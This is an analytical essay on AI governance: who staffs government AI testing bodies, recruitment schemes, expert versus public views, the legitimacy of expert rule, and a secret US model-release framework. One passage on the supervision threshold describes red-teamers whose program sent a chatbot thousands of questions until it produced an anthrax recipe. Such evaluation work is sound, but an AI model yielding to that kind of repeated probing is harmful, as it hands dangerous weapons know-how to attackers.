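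Officials usually say low pay makes recruiting difficult. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that people with the skills to test AI could easily earn more in private companies (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers even average AI specialists, according to America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. But the British institute's top salary for staff below its senior leaders is only about $195,000, and many of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

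A lack of money for posts and unstable leadership probably explain more of the American shortage. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent agency has been filling in since.

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers than either. Since August 2026 it has been able to compel companies to hand over information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, according to Agence Europe. Earlier that year, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has well over 100 responsibilities and that two early hiring rounds brought in 27 technology specialists. The two units that enforce the AI Act employed 71 people in August 2026 (Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing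 New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). The European Commission (2026) expects to fill about 40 more contract posts in 2027, some for lawyers and paralegals.

National governments need specialists as well. Garicano, an economist and former member of the European Parliament, told Epoch AI that the AI Act relies on 55 authorities whose staff are supposed to be highly qualified in AI. If each needed only five such people, the total would be 275, nearly four times the present staff of the Commission's two enforcement units. Of the three governments, the EU best supports the claim that a shortage of experts limits who can steer AI.

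### Recruitment drives and fellowships

The US government launched Tech Force in December 2025 to bring early-career technologists into federal agencies for two years, aiming for 1,000 people in the first cohort. More than 35,000 people had expressed interest by January, according to Nextgov's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026), though many may never have applied.

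Agencies had hired about 200 people by May, but only 10 had started work. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by mid-November. Those 500 are half the goal and about 1.4 per cent of the people who had expressed interest by January. One agency's technology chief complained of slow onboarding. Another official said that the legal preference for military veterans had made hiring harder, and his agency temporarily put him on leave after he said so.

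The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs Tech Force, identified 1,829 technology candidates from this and other schemes whom agencies could hire immediately, so a lack of qualified people doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. The US Digital Corps, an older and smaller scheme, may show how to avoid the delay. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains that one agency formally employed all the Corps's fellows and lent them to the others, so each fellow needed to go through hiring only once.

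Tech Force applicants can qualify on their skills, without a particular degree, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *OPM Extends Tech Force Deadline as Program Tests New Federal Hiring Model*. But Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) describes the first lists of candidates, which were for software and data engineers, so most recruits will probably build government systems rather than judge advanced models. Recruits can keep shares in technology companies while they serve, whereas Ian Hogarth, who chairs the British institute, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, before its value rose enormously.

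Private fellowships are a more direct way into AI safety. MATS, an American programme, pays people for several months while an established researcher supervises them. Anthropic runs a similar fellowship, which in recent rounds paid $3,850 a week and did not require a doctorate. These schemes are the field's closest equivalent to a paid apprenticeship. They suit people without family money who can leave another job for a temporary one, but the companies and donors that fund the places also decide who gets them.

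Some legislators' advisers come through similar schemes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays the salaries of technology specialists who work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in 2023 that much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic. Choosing the fellows gives a funder some influence over which views legislators hear, even if it doesn't tell the fellows what to recommend. Without such money, though, many offices would have nobody who understood the subject.

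### From universities to companies

Universities used to employ many of the people who could judge an AI system without working for its maker. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Stanford's AI Index puts the share at 70.7 per cent in 2022, with 20 per cent staying in universities. So the share had stopped rising before the recent surge in pay, when companies began offering a few researchers as much as $100 million.

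Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies were hiring AI professors at eight times the rate of 2006. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after AI professors left American universities for companies, the students they would have taught founded fewer AI start-ups. Doctoral students in American computer science usually receive a stipend and free tuition, so this route costs families less than law school. If professors leave, the number of doctoral places falls for reasons unrelated to AI doing beginners' work.

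AI may now be doing some of that work inside the laboratories. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it wanted an AI research intern by September 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the newsletter Latent Space reported that "Jakub", evidently chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, thought the company finally had one. Latent Space had used the model heavily on practical tasks before the launch and judged it a fully capable AI engineer.

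Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that no model it tested met the standard it expects of its own employees. But a model below that standard could still replace an intern, especially if it costs less and runs overnight, because supervisors already expect to correct interns' mistakes.

None of this shows that laboratories are hiring fewer junior researchers, and the British institute is still advertising for them. The closest evidence is Raymond and Dillon's finding that large firms cut junior coding jobs after adopting Copilot, but most of those firms were not developing AI.

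### Outsiders in a young field

Many people in AI safety did not take a standard route into the field. Anthropic has told applicants on its careers page that only about half of its technical staff had earlier experience in machine learning, about half had doctorates, and several had never been to college. One of its co-founders, Chris Olah, became a leading researcher on the inner workings of AI models without a university degree. Another, Jack Clark, used to be a journalist. The field requires no licence or exam, and an unknown researcher can get noticed by posting a good experiment online.

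But someone can be new to AI and still come from a privileged background. A public health researcher who joins the British institute brings different knowledge, but may have gone to the same few universities as their new colleagues. There seem to be no published figures on the socio-economic background of technical staff at these institutes or laboratories. The nearest are the Sutton Trust's figures on the schooling of technology company chiefs, which don't cover the people who test models.

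The publicly known careers suggest that people who steer AI come from a narrow range of institutions. Harvard, Oxford, OpenAI and Google DeepMind recur, although the best-known people are also the most likely to have famous employers. Jan Brauner, the first member of the EU's AI safety unit, came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. The American centre, CAISI, can bring in outsiders as guest researchers as well as through ordinary federal jobs, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, but a guest usually needs an employer willing to lend them.

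Larson's history of the professions gives some reason to expect a young field to close as it ages and standardises its training. AI safety already has some informal entry standards, such as a paper at a major conference or a place on a well-known fellowship. If regulators require certified auditors, which would make sense for other reasons, the certificate could become a fixed barrier to entry. But it could also help people without connections get in, as Redbird found published requirements did in other occupations.

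### Control without expertise

The people who understand AI best may not be the ones who control it. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Fortune described its planned voting structure that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's shares, elects a majority of the board, and the seven co-founders keep control of almost everything else.

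Public shareholders will own much of Anthropic but have almost no control. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing their voting power. That power therefore comes with the office they hold and depends very little on how much they own. Trustees don't need technical expertise either, since people who have served include the heads of a global health charity and a national security think tank.

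The founders got their voting power partly because of their expertise. They had worked with OpenAI, several of them as leading researchers, and investors backed them largely for that reason. But a better researcher who joins today gets a salary and some shares, and no part of the controlling vote, so training twice as many experts would not change who controls the company.

Experts whom a company can't replace can still put pressure on its owners. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Safety staff acting in small numbers have less protection. In October 2026 three researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed said their treatment could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI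 Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This is only their side of the dispute. If AI takes over more of the research, a threat to resign will carry less weight, even from hundreds of people.

Governments can also overrule or silence their experts. In October 2026 the White House planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and to the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which the centre is part of. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and some critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings. Others think that working closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The British institute publishes its findings but cannot regulate anyone, and companies don't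 tell it how they train their best models.

Officials still need experts to understand what they are deciding. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws. The British institute tested the model and within six days published findings that security experts cited widely. In the United States, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access weeks later, according to the Institute for Progress. Companies there share details of their models with the government voluntarily, and the government had funded few people who could test them. The objection about ownership and office shows that experts don't rule, but without them a government would have to rely on what the companies chose to tell it.

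### Will anyone need these experts in the 2030s?

A lawyer who couldn't get a first job in 2024, at age 25, would probably have become a partner in the mid-2030s. By then AI may do a partner's work, so firms may not need the partners they failed to train. Lovett's estimated shortage, between about 2030 and 2045, falls in the same period. This objection is strongest in professions where it takes ten years or more to become senior.

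This argument has less force in AI itself, because people there become senior quickly. Davies, for example, was leading a team at 25. If laboratories and institutes had hired no beginners between 2023 and 2026, they would already be short of experienced staff, or would be within a year or two. The shortage would also be easier to repair, because a government that started hiring again could have competent testers in about three years, much sooner than a profession that takes ten years to train people. Recruitment drives such as Tech Force therefore make more sense in AI than they would in law.

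Garicano answers the timing objection by arguing that somebody must be able to correct the AI, which takes more knowledge than the AI has. He calls this level of knowledge the supervision threshold. His example is a schoolchild who hands in essays written by ChatGPT. The essays are better than anything the child could write, so the child can't see what is wrong with them, and never learns to because ChatGPT keeps writing them. If AI still makes mistakes in ten or fifteen years, he expects a shortage of people who can catch them. He thinks companies might still train some beginners, though fewer, by having them review AI's output.

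Epoch AI's finding suggests that he is right about the present, since no model it tested met the standard it sets for its own employees. Other employers might expect less, however, and a test from November 2026 cannot show what models will do in 2035. Someone could accept the result and still expect AI to surpass senior staff by 2030.

If AI does pass that level, Garicano's threshold would rise above everyone, and hiring more trainees now would not produce anyone able to correct it by knowing more. People would need other ways to check, such as the one the British institute's attackers used in May 2026, when their program sent a chatbot thousands of questions until it gave a recipe for anthrax. They did not have to know more than the chatbot about everything, but someone had to recognise that the recipe would work. A mathematician can likewise use a computer to check a proof that is too long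 to read. Neither method helps much with questions that no test can answer, such as whether a company should release a model at all.

The threshold could also rise gradually, with AI outdoing most lawyers, engineers and officials some years before it outdoes the best. Garicano expects the group who gain most from working with AI to shrink as that happens. The group able to correct AI would also shrink each year, even if every firm kept hiring beginners. Those left would be the people who had become most skilled before the threshold reached them, and many of them would have started work before 2023.

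## Is AI governance less legitimate if few people have the expertise for it?

A few experts can govern AI legitimately if an elected government appoints them and can replace them, and if outsiders can check their work. A shortage of expertise makes that checking harder because few outsiders know enough to do it.

Legitimacy can mean the right to rule or public acceptance. Surveys and experiments can measure only acceptance, so deciding whether an agency has the right to its power requires argument.

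### Input, output and throughput

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of democratic legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from people's participation in politics, mainly through elections, and output legitimacy comes from laws and policies that solve people's problems. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the officials who turn participation into policy work competently and openly, answer for their decisions, and listen to the people affected.

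Suppose a government sets up an agency that must approve each powerful AI model before its maker can release it.

| Kind of legitimacy | What the agency needs | What a shortage of experts does |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A law passed by elected representatives, and a minister who answers for the agency | Legislators may not understand the power they are handing over |
| Throughput | Published rules that apply to every company, reasons for each decision, and a way to object | Few outsiders can check the decisions, and staff may come from the companies they regulate |
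| Output | Dangerous models stay off the market and useful ones reach it | The agency misses dangers or takes too long |

Scharpf thought the European Union had to rely mainly on output for its legitimacy, because Europeans do not directly elect its government and lack a strong common identity. An AI agency might also be tempted to ask people to trust its results, but those are hard to see. If no disaster happens, the agency can't easily show that it prevented one, and a company can't easily show that the model the agency blocked was safe.

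Schmidt argues that a government can partly make up for weak participation with good results, or for poor results with strong participation, but that good procedure makes up for neither. Bad procedure, such as bias or corruption, also makes people doubt the elections and the results. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) still calls good procedure indispensable. These are mostly claims about how the public reacts, so an agency could have sound procedures and get little credit for them.

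### Should the competent rule?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, or rule by people with knowledge. He thinks ignorant voters treat their fellow citizens as a jury treats a defendant when it convicts without paying attention to the evidence. The defendant has good reason to reject that verdict. Brennan's competence principle holds that people have a right not to have incompetent bodies make high-stakes decisions for them. Among other schemes, he discusses a council of knowledgeable citizens that could veto laws but not make them. An AI agency that could block a release but not make a company build anything would have a similar power.

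David Estlund accepts in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that some people know better than others what a government should do. His reply to them is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks authority over other people needs a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept, and that superior knowledge doesn't provide one. If a country gave educated people more votes, others could reasonably reject their rule, because educated people might share biases that come from their class, race or sex, including some that nobody has yet identified.

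On Estlund's view, critics of a closed elite need only a reasonable suspicion that it might be biased, not proof. Experts' backgrounds could therefore matter to their right to rule as well as to public acceptance.

Brennan replies that his principle takes power away from incompetent people without entitling experts to it, and that he would keep democracy if it turned out to make better decisions. He also argues that most people vote for what they think is good for the country, so a group with fewer votes loses less than it might seem to.

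Both philosophers could accept an AI agency, because Estlund objects to experts ruling over citizens, not to elected governments hiring experts. The agency's legitimacy depends on whether the elected government can reject the experts' advice and dismiss them. A legislature with no advisers who understand AI has that power on paper but may not know when to use it. This is the strongest reason to think that a shortage of experts weakens the right to rule, and it has far more to do with having a few hundred advisers than with the number of trainee lawyers.

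Two other writers object to elites that win their places fairly. Michael Young's satire *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), which popularized the word "meritocracy", is set in a Britain of 2034 where schools pick out clever working-class children so efficiently that the working class loses its leaders, and people at the bottom can no longer blame bad luck. The elite then tries to reserve its places for its own children, and the rest revolt. Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that something like this has already happened. He says successful people believe they deserve their success, others feel looked down on, and politicians treat moral choices as technical problems for experts.

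Sandel's complaint would apply even to an AI agency that recruited perfectly fairly. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but also make a biological attack slightly more likely. Testers can estimate both effects, but their skill at testing doesn't qualify them to decide how much extra risk the public should bear.

### Do people care who decides?

The best experiments on this concern gender. For *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018) showed Americans a made-up news story about an eight-member committee of state legislators setting penalties for sexual harassment. In some versions the committee was all male, and in others it had four men and four women. People thought the balanced committee's procedure was fairer whatever it decided. They also thought better of its decision, but only when the committee had reduced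 the penalties.

The benefit disappeared in a preliminary version with one woman and seven men, according to Pacific Standard's *To Most People, All-Male Lawmaking Bodies Are Seen as Less Legitimate*. When the committee was balanced, men's agreement with a decision to reduce penalties rose twice as much as women's, according to Good Authority's *Americans don't like it when men and only men make decisions* (2017). The researchers think the committee's composition influenced women less because they already had firmer opinions on harassment. Most people have no firm opinion about how to test an AI model, so they may also judge an AI agency partly by who runs it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

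Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2025), in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, repeated the experiment with more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies. This time an eight-member city council required some workers to take a training course, either on sexual harassment or on the mistreatment of farm animals. Some people read that the council was balanced because a rule required parties to put forward equal numbers of men and women. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people rated balanced councils than all-male ones.

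| Subject and council | Procedure and trust | The decision itself |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, balanced | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Harassment, balanced by a quota | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Farm animals, balanced | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Farm animals, balanced by a quota | 0.65 | 0.12 |

An effect of 0.85 would move an average rating to about the 80th percentile of ratings of the all-male council. The effect is probably smaller in everyday life, because one of the questions about procedure told people to think about the council's gender balance. The questions about the decision gave no such instruction, and the effect there was only 0.14, which moves an average rating to about the 56th percentile. In Britain and the United States, people rated the decision on harassment no higher when a quota had produced the balance than when the council was all male. If they feel the same way about class, a quota for working-class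 officials would do less for public acceptance than wider recruitment that produced the same mix.

Evidence on class is thinner and mostly concerns individual politicians. In *Do Humble Beginnings Help?*, Vivyan, Wagner and colleagues asked voters to choose between invented politicians whose parents had different jobs. British and German voters preferred those from humbler homes, while in Austria the parents' jobs made little difference. Voters tended to like politicians whose origins matched the class the voters identified with, and were not rewarding politicians for working their way up.

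In a separate German experiment, voters rated invented candidates from working-class families about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than those from upper-middle-class families. *The Persistent Impact of Politicians' Working-Class Backgrounds on Citizens' Sense of Representation* (Wagner, 2025) found that this kind of advantage lasts as politicians rise in four European countries, even though voters stop seeing them as working class. A senior regulator from a working-class family might therefore still reassure people decades later.

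According to the Minnesota Daily, a study by Ashley Sorensen, then a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, found that people who read that Congress was gaining working-class members reported more trust in government than people who read that it had very few. But part of the difference could be because the first story was good news and the second was bad.

None of these experiments tested attitudes to appointed specialists. The closest is a Norwegian experiment in *The Legitimacy of Representation* (Arnesen and Peters, 2018), in which people were more willing to accept decisions from a group that resembled them and had expertise in the subject. If this also holds for AI, people would want experts who are both competent and like them, and a government choosing from a narrow group could offer only competence. But people can react to an agency's make-up only if they know about it,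 and few could name anyone at the institutes that test AI models. They may care more about whether someone like them could have got in, as did the young men who turned against China's Qing dynasty after it abolished the civil service examination.

### Do experts' backgrounds change their decisions?

Background sometimes changes decisions, mostly where people disagree about values. The political scientist Nicholas Carnes found that members of Congress who had done working-class jobs voted further to the left on economic questions than colleagues from other occupations. Members' education and wealth made no clear difference. Jacob Grumbach studied the class of members' parents, which is more relevant here because access to the professions affects which family backgrounds professionals come from. He found that Democrats from working-class families voted further to the left, but Republicans from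 such families did not.

Legislators write bills as well as vote on them. Between 2005 and 2012, working-class members of the House of Representatives were no more likely than similar colleagues to introduce bills on social welfare. They also did not write more safeguards into those bills to make officials carry them out as intended. There were so few working-class members that the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

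Results for judges are similar. Researchers who compared male and female American judges in 13 areas of law found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where men were about ten percentage points less likely to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men were also more likely to side with that person when a woman sat on the panel. *Gender Representation and Collective Decision-Making in Expert Committees* (Megalokonomou, 2026) studies five-member panels of the Greek Supreme Court, to which judges are assigned nearly at random. Panels with more women rejected more appeals, but mainly when at least three of the five judges were women. One or two outsiders on a committee may therefore not change its decisions or its reputation.

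Central bankers resemble AI officials more closely, because they are unelected specialists with great power. Ulrike Malmendier, Stefan Nagel and Zhen Yan found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates were more inclined to favour higher rates if they had lived through higher inflation, though all had the same forecasts. In a study of central banks in several countries, Friedrich Göhlmann and Roland Vaubel found that former central bank staff accepted less inflation than former politicians did, and that careers mattered more than education.

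Neither study looked at the class these central bankers came from. Applied to AI, they suggest that someone's previous employer may influence their decisions more than their parents' jobs do. An agency could hire testers from every class and still have a narrow outlook if they had all worked at the same two or three AI companies. A tester's class background doesn't affect whether a chatbot's recipe for a poison would work, but it is more likely to affect which dangers they look for, or how they weigh lost jobs against faster growth.

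### Where AI experts and the public differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, over the following weeks, about 1,000 experts, found mainly through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts were also more likely to be more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, at 47 per cent compared with 11 per cent of the public. When Pew asked the public again in June 2025, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned and 50 per cent were more concerned than excited.

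Experts may be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI. But hopeful people may also be more likely to go into AI, and many experts earn their living from it. The high share of men among experts explains a little of the gap. About 63 per cent of the male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36 per cent of the female experts. If half the experts had been women and opinions within each sex had stayed the same, about 50 per cent of experts would have expected a positive effect, still almost three times the public's figure. Pew didn't report experts' class backgrounds, so the same calculation isn't possible for class.

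AI experts and the public agree about policy more than their different outlooks on AI suggest. Both want more control over how AI affects their own lives, and both worry more that the government will regulate too little than too much. An agency of typical AI experts would therefore not necessarily be softer on companies than the public wants. But it might approve risks that the public would refuse, because it would expect larger benefits.

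### A framework the public cannot read

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the American government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The White House met its deadline of 1 August. But it would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

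Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to items including the framework's text, the names of its "trusted partners" and the legal authority behind it. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It withheld the seven-page framework itself, citing rules that protect classified information, material covered by other secrecy laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration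 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

The framework is voluntary, but the government has other powers. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, reported in October 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It described the overall result as a licensing system in practice. If that is right, the United States already has something like the imaginary agency in the table above, but without its published rules.

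Some secrecy about the government's tests makes sense. If it published the exact tests, companies could train their models to pass them, and attackers could learn which weaknesses to look for. These reasons don't easily justify hiding the legal authority for the tests. Congressional committees can inspect the secret work of intelligence agencies, and a similar arrangement could cover the tests.

Even if the government hired officials from every part of society, outsiders could not tell whether it treated rival companies alike while its AI framework remained unpublished. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports a suspicion that the secrecy could hide corruption. Nobody has shown that it does, but honest officials cannot clear themselves if the rules they followed are secret. The secrecy also wastes the country's expertise, since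 a professor who could find a flaw in the framework cannot read it.

### Asking the public

Governments can also consult ordinary people through citizens' assemblies or juries. Members are chosen by lottery, usually adjusted to match the population by age, sex and education. They hear from specialists, discuss the question and make recommendations. Germann, in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, notes that several studies found such panels increased political trust and belief in legitimacy, but that researchers have tended to test idealised versions.

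In 2019 researchers in England held two juries on AI, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to decide whether an AI system's accuracy mattered more than its ability to explain its decisions. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, they generally preferred accuracy. For shortlisting job applicants and choosing offenders for rehabilitation, they thought explanations mattered at least as much. Lay people can therefore weigh a technical trade-off and reach different answers for different uses.

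AI companies have consulted the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. About half of the resulting list overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself. Anthropic trained one model on each, and the model with the public's rules did as well on tests of language and maths and showed less social bias. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution of the models it sold. The public influenced the company but had no power over it, because Anthropic organised the exercise, edited the suggestions and chose what to do with them.

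Citizens' assemblies have more effect when elected politicians have agreed to act on their recommendations. In 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. Parliament then called a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters backed the change in 2018. Any legitimacy the change has comes mainly from that vote.

### Can lay members challenge specialists?

Lay people often defer to specialists when they decide things together. In German criminal courts, ordinary citizens vote on verdicts with professional judges. Gerhard Casper and Hans Zeisel found in 1972 that disagreement by the lay judges changed the verdict on guilt in only about 1.4 per cent of cases. Only the professional judges had read the case files beforehand. Lay members of an AI agency would be at a similar disadvantage, because they would depend on the specialists to tell them what a test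 had found.

Lay people have sometimes challenged specialists successfully. In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists taught themselves enough virology and statistics to argue with the scientists who ran drug trials. They persuaded researchers to admit patients who were already taking other medicines, and they won seats on the committees that planned the trials. In his history of the movement, *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein noted that most of these activists were white, educated, middle-class men, so even this successful challenge drew on a fairly narrow group. The activists also grew more distant from other patients as they became experts.

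Lay members would probably be more useful on a separate panel than in one or two seats on a committee of testers. The panel could call its own specialists, including critics of the agency, and require the agency to answer in public. English and American jurors already deliberate without the judge. Five days of hearings for each new model would take up much of a 30-day review, so it would be better for the panel to set limits in advance, such as the largest acceptable increase in the risk of an attack. The testers would then measure each model against the panel's limits.
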